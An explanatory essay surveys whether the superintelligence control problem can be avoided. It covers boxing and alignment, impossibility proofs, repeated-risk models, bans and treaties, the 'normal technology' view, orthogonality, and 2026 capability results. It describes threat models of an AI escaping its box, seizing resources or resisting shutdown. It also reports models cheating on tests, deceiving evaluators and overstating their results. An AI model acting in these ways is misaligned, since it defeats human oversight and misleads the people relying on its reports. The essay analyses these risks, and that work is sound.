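# Can the control problem for superintelligence be avoided, and what are the options?

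## What is the control problem, and what would it mean to avoid it?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, long-range planning and persuasion. The control problem is how to ensure that such a machine does what its makers, or humanity as a whole, want. Most researchers who work on it are looking for a direct solution, meaning a method that makes the superintelligence itself safe. Others have asked whether people could avoid needing one. That might be possible if superintelligence can't be built, if it would be harmless without special effort, or if people could agree not to build it.

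In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

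Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition. The condition is strange because Good expected the machine to supply the method of controlling it, so people would have to trust the machine before they had a way to make it trustworthy. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a short autobiographical note that Barrat obtained, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between nations would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

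The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the control problem its standard wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asks how the sponsor of a project to build superintelligence can make sure that the result would realise the sponsor's goals. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) takes this passage as its starting point. This is what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party must get another to act on its behalf. An employer, though, can usually understand what an employee is doing and can dismiss one who does it badly.

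A superintelligent machine could cause harm without being hostile. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reproduces an explanation by Daniel Dewey, who studied AI risk at Oxford. Many tasks go better with more physical resources, and a superintelligent system would be very good at acquiring them, so it could leave people with almost none. Dewey separated the control problem from some other dangers, such as oppressive governments using superintelligence for violence. Governments could do this even if the machine obeyed them perfectly.

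### Two families of direct solution

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises the two families into which Bostrom sorted the direct solutions. One of these, capability control, limits what the machine can do. Its makers might box it by isolating it physically or restricting the information that passes in and out. They might also stunt it with poor hardware or data, set tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous, or make it depend on rewards that only people can hand out.

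Motivation selection shapes what the machine aims at. The makers could write ethical rules into it, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, or teach it to stay within certain constraints, an approach Bostrom calls domesticity. They could give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than they can write themselves. Or they could start with a mind that is already benign, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent. Most current work on motivation is called alignment, which means giving an AI aims that match what people intend or value.

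Bostrom acknowledged the weaknesses. A machine in total isolation is useless, and any channel of communication gives it a chance to talk someone into letting it out. A machine that works for rewards may doubt that people will deliver them. A superintelligence told to maximise happiness might follow the instruction literally by destroying life on Earth and running fast computer simulations of happy thoughts. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. Long-term safety would therefore depend on getting the machine's motivation right, and philosophers have not yet produced a satisfactory formal account of what people value.

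This is the main reason for trying to avoid the control problem. Another is that people can make mistakes with weaker systems and try again, but they might not get a second chance after the first uncontrolled superintelligence. A few researchers also think control is impossible in principle, and if they are right, avoiding the problem is the only safe option.

### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

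The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues borrows from Alan Turing's work of the 1930s. Turing considered whether a single procedure could take any program, together with its input, and always tell correctly whether the program would eventually stop or run for ever. He proved that no such procedure exists. This is the halting problem, and Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve it:

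1. Suppose that a function Harm(R, D) exists. It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. A controller could then allow exactly the harmless programs to run.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, once T has stopped, carries out a routine that harms people.
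3. T runs in isolation and can hurt nobody. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and it never reaches the harmful routine if T runs for ever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "true" means that T stops, and "false" means that it does not.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would settle the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by further assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program that any computer can run, and that it could act harmfully. If so, no general method could guarantee its containment. They also conclude from Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, that no general procedure can determine whether a program is superintelligent, so people may not know when such a machine exists.

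The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can correctly judge whether every possible program is safe. A particular program may still be provably safe, just as a programmer can often prove that a particular program stops. Even Yampolskiy, a pessimist, grants that engineers can verify a simple program for playing noughts and crosses line by line. Engineers have used formal verification to prove properties of restricted classes of programs, including those for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling.

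Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such techniques cannot be extended to a machine with powerful sensors that takes the state of the world as its input. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that Turing's theorem does not establish. The makers of a superintelligence would also choose which program to write, so they would not have to judge arbitrary programs.

A cautious controller also has an easier job than the one in the proof, which must both block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A cautious controller could run only programs that someone had proved safe, and refuse the rest. It would refuse many harmless programs, but computability theory doesn't forbid it. The hard parts would be defining harm to people precisely enough for a proof, and writing a useful superintelligence that passed. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow that approximate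 methods might reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to as low as one likes, though never to zero, and people already run billions of programs with some remaining chance of error.

Rudnick gives a shorter argument, from definitions alone. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and anyone who can limit what it does must be at least as intelligent as it is, so no human can limit it. The second premise is the weak one, and Rudnick raises a counterexample to it. The parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* takes over the muscles of ants and makes them climb to a high leaf and bite down, though it is no more intelligent than the ant. Rudnick responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences, for which no counterexample is known. The restricted premise comes close to asserting the conclusion, and it needs support beyond the definitions.

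Yampolskiy's case is broader. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done this for the control problem. He takes the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway.
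- Under implicit control it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it waits for no command, and takes the passenger to a gym because exercise would do them good.

Each successive option on the list shifts more of the judgement from the person to the machine. This leaves less room for foolish or malicious human orders, but it also means people are less in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety. He thinks the most anyone can hope for is "safer AI", and he does not count partial safety as safety when human extinction is at stake.

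Yampolskiy's argument depends heavily on his standard of control. The car that pulls over safely, or finds the rest stop, looks like a decent outcome for the passenger, but it comes without a guarantee. Yampolskiy requires one because a self-improving machine could turn a small flaw into a disaster. The researchers he quotes on the other side mostly aim lower. Tobias Baumann put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of more pessimistic colleagues. He reasoned that designers have complete freedom over an AI's internal structure and goals, and that only one approach out of many has to work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, noted that AI systems could learn human values from vast written and filmed records of behaviour, and that companies have a commercial motive to make this work because one household robot that cooked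 the family cat for dinner would finish the industry. Paul Christiano argued that clean algorithmic problems are usually solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of impossibility.

Yampolskiy correctly complains that these are opinions without proofs, but the same is true of much of the pessimists' case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, held that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every mind design that anyone could ever think of. He considered the problem solvable, and thought he would feel relaxed about it given 200 years and no penalty for failure, but he also thought it likely that nobody would solve it in time. So a person can believe in direct solutions and still want to delay the point at which the world needs one.

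According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that earlier models cheated on tests and deceived evaluators, but judges that alignment looks increasingly solvable.

### The chain of conditions

People face the control problem only if four things are true: superintelligence is possible, someone builds it, it acts on goals of its own rather than carrying out bounded tasks that people set, and those goals are bad for people unless someone takes care to make them good. If any one of these is false and stays false, people don't need to solve the problem directly.

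Each option for avoiding the control problem depends on one condition. Sceptics think superintelligence is impossible or extremely remote. Bans, treaties and the use of force against those who try to build it are meant to ensure that nobody does. People who favour tool AI, which answers questions and performs bounded tasks, hope to get the benefits without a machine that pursues goals. Others expect high intelligence to bring good conduct, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, which claims that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Enhancing people fits this pattern less neatly. Superintelligence is defined relative to human intelligence, so machines would never become superintelligent if human intelligence improved as fast as theirs.

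*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) gives a shorter argument for existential risk. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper derives four stories in which humanity survives. Scientific barriers stop progress, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The barriers and the ban would avoid the control problem, while detecting and disabling dangerous systems would solve it directly. The story about goals could be either, depending on whether the systems develop good goals without anyone having to instill them.

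Cappelen and colleagues compare their survival stories to layers of Swiss cheese, because disaster happens only if every layer fails. For illustration, if each of four layers had an even chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all four would fail one time in sixteen, or about 6%. The risk is higher if the same cause can make several layers fail. A fierce race between countries, for example, could both wreck a ban and leave developers too little time for safety work. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to dismiss the risk would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. They also warn that AI of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough to cause disaster, so a proof that superintelligence is impossible would not eliminate the risk.

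### What society could do

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys other writers' proposals, up to 2014, for responding to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. Apart from technical designs, the proposals are of five kinds: do nothing, integrate AGI with society, regulate research, enhance humans, or relinquish the technology.

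Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that doing nothing is reasonable only for someone confident of at least one of four propositions: AGI is very remote, it carries no major risk, nobody can do useful work on the problem yet, or the destruction of humanity would not matter. (Some writers have defended the last of these.) They thought such confidence unjustified. They noted that experts disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, which is as much a reason to doubt that it is far off as to doubt that it is near.

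Writers who favour integration would fit AGIs into existing laws and markets. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people should care less about what AGIs want than about whether they respect property rights. Humans might then live like pensioners, who no longer produce anything but whose wealth the young leave alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered with the history of British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but it did not cover their feed. They also raised a deeper objection, that humans could not enforce the rules against AGIs for long. The enforcers would have to be other AGIs that reliably shared human values, and anyone who could build those would already have a direct solution to the control problem.

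They were more favourable to regulation, partly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. Proposals ranged from review boards for risky research to an international treaty under which states would prohibit such research once a body of experts found cause for concern. Enhancement would make humans and machines more evenly matched. They found uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, the most promising form of enhancement, but suspected that it would only delay the problem, because machines designed from scratch would be easier to improve than copies of brains. Relinquishment goes furthest, since it means giving up the research itself.

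One requirement in their survey applies to all five responses. A proposal must include a way to ensure that most AGIs, or nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. Even if one laboratory has a perfect direct solution, a careless laboratory without it could still build a dangerous AGI. Similarly, a country that renounces superintelligence could still be harmed by one that its neighbours build.

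### Dewey's model of repeated risk

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, turned this worry into a simple model. A fast takeoff is a rise to superintelligence too quick for people to correct mistakes. If every AI project carries some risk of causing an existential catastrophe this way, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially with the number of projects until something ends the period of risk.

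In the simplest case, each project has the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, so humanity survives *n* projects with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the risk is 2% per project, the chance of surviving 50 projects is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, and the chance of surviving 100 is about 13%. Halving the risk to 1% raises the chance of surviving 50 projects to about 61%. To keep that chance at 90%, developers would have to reduce the risk of each project to about 0.2%.

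So safety work that lowers *p* to some fixed level slows the decay but does not stop it. The decay levels off only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. For example, if the first project carried a 2% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, humanity's chance of surviving the endless series would be about 96%.

Independence is a questionable assumption here as well. Suppose nobody knows whether fast takeoff is dangerous at all, and there is an even chance that every project is harmless and an even chance that each carries a 4% risk. The average risk per project is still 2%, but the chance of surviving 50 projects is about 56%, because there may never have been any danger. The exact figures deserve little weight, but even with these corrections, a small risk adds up when it is taken many times. The slides for an earlier talk, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*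 (Dewey, 2014), make the same point about accidents when a single powerful technology is used many times.

Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk. They differ in how much of the control problem somebody has to solve first.

| Strategy | How it could end the risk | Does it need a control solution? |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination | States agree to restrict dangerous projects and enforce the agreement | Not to begin with, unless they use powerful AI as the enforcer |
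| Sovereign AI | An autonomous superintelligence prevents dangerous projects by its own action | Yes, a complete one, since nobody supervises it |
| AI-empowered project | A group uses powerful AI to gain the means of stopping everyone else | Yes, at least for the AI that the group uses |
| Other decisive technological advantage | A group gains the same power from some other technology | No, provided that the technology does not itself depend on advanced AI |

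Dewey added that a strategy has to work even if governments nationalise or restrict projects. It also has to allow for the extra work of solving some form of the control problem on top of building the AI, and for the many projects that will be unable or unwilling to do that work. This last requirement counts against any plan that consists only of publishing a good safety method and hoping that everyone adopts it.

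### A test for every option

The table points to three possibilities for any proposal to get round the control problem. An option *avoids* the problem if it keeps one of the four conditions false permanently, without anyone having to control a superintelligence along the way. It *postpones* the problem if it keeps the condition false only for a time. Postponement can be very valuable to someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that the problem is solvable but not soon. However, people still have to find a direct solution, and the value of the delay depends on how they use it. An option has a *hidden step* if it seems to avoid the problem but some part of it works only if people can already control a very capable AI. The plan to integrate AGIs with society has this flaw, because it needs trustworthy AGIs to police the rest.

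Whether a proposal avoids the control problem can depend on small details. Carl Shulman, cited in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, suggested that machine intelligences could serve as treaty inspectors, with unlimited access to state secrets if they could report only violations. A treaty with human inspectors would avoid the control problem for as long as it held, but if the inspectors were superintelligent, the parties would have to solve the problem before inspections began.

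## Might superintelligence never arrive?

If superintelligence never exists, nobody will have to control it. People who think the danger needs no special action usually make one of three claims. Some say superintelligence is impossible in principle. Others think it is possible, but so far off that planning for it now is a waste of effort. A third group expects AI to keep improving but to spread through society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. Only the first claim, if true, means that the control problem will never arise.

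### Is it impossible?

Sotala and Yampolskiy collect the main arguments that superintelligence is impossible. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds are already universal reasoners. Computers are universal in a similar way, since any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If people can in principle understand anything a machine can, computers could at most speed up the testing and refining of theories.

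The weak point of this argument is the phrase "given enough time". A computer from 1980 could in principle run a modern weather model, but it would finish the forecast long after the day being forecast. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that, other things being equal, an AI that only thought twice as fast as any person would beat people at any intellectual task with a time limit, including tasks that need social skill.

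The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that nobody has a good example of an algorithm that people could keep improving without limit. This is a fair objection to the more extreme accounts of an intelligence explosion, but superintelligence only requires improvement to continue well past the human level. Chess programs cannot improve beyond perfect play, yet they overtook the best human players while still far from perfect.

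Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, doubts that a single computer could become superintelligent, because societies of many minds always outmatch individual ones. He expects superintelligence to come from the "global brain", the combined intelligence of everyone on Earth. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AI need not stay on one computer. Many copies of it could work together as a network, and enough copies might make up most of the global brain.

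So machines might gain a decisive advantage through copying, speed and coordination, even if no single machine ever thought better than a clever person. A recent case shows the scale. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century without sleep, in less than four days. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen it.)

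### Is it too far off?

In June 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun dismissed the treaty proposed in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). He compared it to banning jet engines in 1920, when nobody had a working jet engine or knew enough about one to write sensible rules for it.

The comparison is a good argument against detailed rules for machines that nobody understands, but a weaker one against preparing. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so the technology was only 19 years away. Engineers could also learn from crashes, whereas the case for early work on superintelligence rests on the fear that people may not survive the first serious failure.

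LeCun has technical reasons for thinking superintelligence is distant. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises a July 2025 conversation with LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He called large language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI because they lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He also objected that they use a fixed amount of computation on every response.

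The evidence since then is mixed. Agents that work for days and solve a famous problem are reasoning and planning in some useful sense, and developers now let models use more computation on harder questions. LeCun's doubts about memory have held up better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a group that measures AI progress, reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience in a test based on a complex board game. Even if language models can't lead to superintelligence, another method might, and LeCun is looking for one.

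The philosopher Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues against delay on different grounds. He accepts that work on AI will probably produce a machine with general intelligence, but he considers it very improbable that a superintelligence would be unfriendly. He thinks fear of this should not hold up the benefits of AI, such as better cancer treatment. He compares the choice to going for a jog, which briefly raises the risk of a heart attack but is still worth it.

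Agar distinguishes unsolved problems that people can expect to solve from those they can't. In 2016 nobody could build a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but designers only had to keep doing what they were doing. By contrast, no existing trend points towards a time machine that could fetch a live *Tyrannosaurus*. Agar thinks the control problem is like the battery problem, because he expects machines to become capable agents gradually. He argues that the early ones will be clumsy, so people will notice and correct their bad behaviour, and that delaying AI research would also delay the solution.

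The jogging comparison works only if the risk is small. Agar thinks it is small because faults will show while the agents are still weak. That reasoning fails if an agent hides its faults, or if agents improve faster than people can examine them.

### Will it spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, stated the third claim most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a sudden leap in what AI can do need not cause a sudden change in society.

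Much of their evidence comes from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn by crashing. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

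Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. They think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people gain it from tools. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

This comparison rests on an unstated assumption that the AI on the human side does what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that somebody has to ensure this, but expect familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what each system can access to be enough. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard. They think people will face an easier version of the control problem and solve it as they go.

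They prefer resilience to prevention. Resilience means strengthening society's defences, for example by fixing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that harm is less likely and less severe wherever it comes from. Prevention means keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. They argue that prevention would be hard to enforce because the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if that one barrier failed. They admit that some of their recommendations, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if their forecast is wrong.

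To their credit, they have said what would count against them:

- AI clearly outperforms trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that it will do neither, because chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and people are already close to the limit.
- Developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they wrote in November 2025 with three people who hold the opposite view, defines this as AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and act alone at least as well as the best humans.
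- AI systems start to improve themselves in a repeating cycle. A footnote to the September guide concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens.

High benchmark scores are not on the list. The joint essay says that AI might reach the top of most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor updated their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. He agreed with them about jobs, because US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, but he disagreed about safety. They noted that attackers can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it, so their argument about misuse relies on stronger defences rather than slow adoption.

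A machine could also act against its makers before anyone else had adopted it. AI companies are among the fastest adopters of their own products. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that most people he met at leading laboratories did all their coding through AI (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms is therefore little reassurance about what happens inside the laboratories.

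### What happened in 2026

AI scores on benchmarks rose quickly in 2026. Clark reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, which may be about as high as flaws in the test allow. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, though only 70.3% with the standard setup. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, appeared the same month. The joint essay's prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 was too cautious, at least in mathematics.

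Ordinary work is proving harder for models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular tasks of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models scored 65% on average.

The most important evidence concerns AI research itself, because an intelligence explosion depends on automating it. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique and compared the results with a recent human invention, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated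 their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still fell short. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models missed the target on a different test, made up of 25 machine-learning research problems.

Epoch AI compared the models with only one human invention, and other evidence suggests the opposite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model carrying out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. It also quotes Anthropic, which said in June that full self-improvement had not yet happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November says that AI systems now write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas,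 while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The remaining human work limits how much machines can speed up research. If people must do a fraction *h* of the research and machines do the rest almost instantly, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. That is twice as fast if people do half, and a hundred times as fast if they do 1%. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that this could give a false sense of security, because most of the acceleration comes when the last human tasks disappear. A poor result on inventing new methods is therefore to be expected whether or not a sudden acceleration is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last tasks to be hard to automate, because they depend on slow experiments in the real world.

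Forecasts reflect this disagreement. The three people on the other side of the joint essay had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. In November 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2033 (Thomas Larsen) and 2035 (Eli Lifland), two to four years later than their April estimates. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the same camp, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* group later published a sequel, and the economic commentator Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, found its economic argument weak even if one accepts its technological argument. These forecasts all predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

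### How sure would someone have to be to do nothing?

Sotala and Yampolskiy compare AI with asteroids. Some models allow for one civilisation-threatening impact every 100,000 years, or a chance of just under 0.1% in the next century. Many models put the risk at a fifth of that or less. People generally agree that ways to prevent an impact are still worth studying.

We can apply the same standard to superintelligence by multiplying the chance that it arrives this century by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if nobody has prepared. For the risk to be as low as 0.1%, someone who puts the second figure at 10% would have to be 99% sure that superintelligence won't arrive this century, and someone who puts it at 1% would have to be 90% sure. After the events of 2026, being 99% sure is unreasonable, and even 90% is hard to defend.

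Even if superintelligence comes slowly, people still need to prepare for it. A slow arrival reduces the danger mainly by giving them time, which helps little if they do nothing with it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to fund research on AI risks and build early warning systems.

They also compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment may likewise turn out to be zero once people know more. They distrust numerical estimates of it because there are no similar past events to base them on. This is a good reason to doubt any precise figure, including a very low one.

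The asteroid standard justifies research and monitoring, which are cheap, but not a ban, which would deprive people of some of the benefits of AI and so needs a stronger case. Agar can therefore consistently welcome some people working on the danger while opposing any delay.

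## Would a superintelligence treat people well without being controlled?

People might be safe from a superintelligence that nobody could control if it had its own reasons to treat them well. It might discover what is right and do it. It might also be safer not seeking power, profit from obeying the law, or be too vulnerable to risk a fight.

### Would it work out what is right?

The most optimistic argument links intelligence to good conduct:

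1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone happens to want. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent being can find out which claims these are.
3. Any being that knows what is right will be motivated to do it. This is moral internalism.
4. Doing what is right includes treating people well.
5. So a superintelligence will treat people well, whatever goals its makers gave it.

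In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) calls the first three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute all of them. Immanuel Kant thought that more rational beings would see more clearly what is moral and be more strongly moved to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know that killing people is wrong and still kill them, because it had no desire to avoid doing wrong.

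The premise that morality favours people is also doubtful. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only total pleasure minus total suffering matters. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine uses the other hundred billion galaxies to maximise pleasure, but this would require people to have some say over the machine's values.

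Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a mind could have almost any final goal however intelligent it was, so intelligence alone would not ensure that a superintelligence treats people well. By intelligence he means roughly skill at finding means to an end, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He holds that Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis, but that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

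The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people slide from it to the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. This criticism is fair, because developers don't pick goals at random. The case for danger therefore also depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and try to stay in existence, because both help with nearly any goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace this claim to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Even a well-intentioned goal could lead to harm. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide.

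In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligence would be out of human control. But they deny that the two together show a risk of extinction, because "intelligence" means something different in each. Orthogonality is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, but a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

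Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. A program that can see robbery and murder as Go strategies already reasons about much more than the game, so it should also be able to question the goal of winning.

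Häggström replies that the program could consider that thought but would reject it. To decide whether another goal is better than its own, a machine needs a standard of comparison, and its current goal is the only one it has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a new goal by whether adopting it leads to more paperclips, and keeping its current goal nearly always leads to more. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker complies, the stronger machine will maintain a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The weaker machine then rewrites its own goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

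Häggström admits that this reply is slightly circular, since it assumes that the machine has a stable final goal, which believers in moral convergence dispute. Real AI systems may also lack a single stable goal. People revise their goals partly because they have many that conflict, and an AI that acquired a mix of drives in training might do the same. But this kind of reflection starts from the drives an agent already has. It could make an AI kinder if the AI already cared a little about people, but it is hard to see why it would do so otherwise. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a related suggestion, that an AI's goals might settle at one of several stable points, depending on where they began. Developers would then have to start the AI near a good one, which is a form of alignment.

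Moral convergence could still be true. If it is, and morality favours people, the danger disappears. Someone who thinks this is 50% likely should therefore halve their estimate of the risk. Häggström, who is sceptical about convergence, puts the existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at roughly 10%. Halving that would leave a risk of about 5%, which is still far too high to ignore.

### Would it be afraid to seek power?

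The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, does not rely on morality at all. He takes an AI that cares only about paperclips and argues that self-interest might hold it back:

1. To gain power, the AI must switch on another AI that specialises in gaining power.
2. The specialist would have different goals and greater strength, so it would take its employer's resources.
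3. A superintelligent AI would foresee this.
4. So it will not seek power.

Gans builds on a model called the jungle economy, in which people get goods by force instead of trade. Every person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. An AI with a strength above 1 and an unlimited appetite for resources would end up with everything.

A newly activated AI, however, has a strength of 0, so Gans asks whether it would pay to become strong. Let *f*(*s*) be what a person of strength *s* owns, and *c*(*y*) the cost of reaching strength *y*. The AI chooses *y* to maximise

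∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*y*</sup> *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

The integral is the total property of everyone weaker than *y*. If each small increase in strength brings in more than it costs, the AI will keep getting stronger until no one is stronger than it. It can pay for each increase with the property it has already taken, provided that the first increase is free.

So far, the AI can simply buy strength. Gans then assumes that it can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, much as a firm divides work among specialists. A specialist in gaining power would want power rather than paperclips. It would become stronger than its employer and take everything, so the employer would make no paperclips. The employer can make some if it stays weak, so it trades for materials and employs only research specialists, which can't seize anything.

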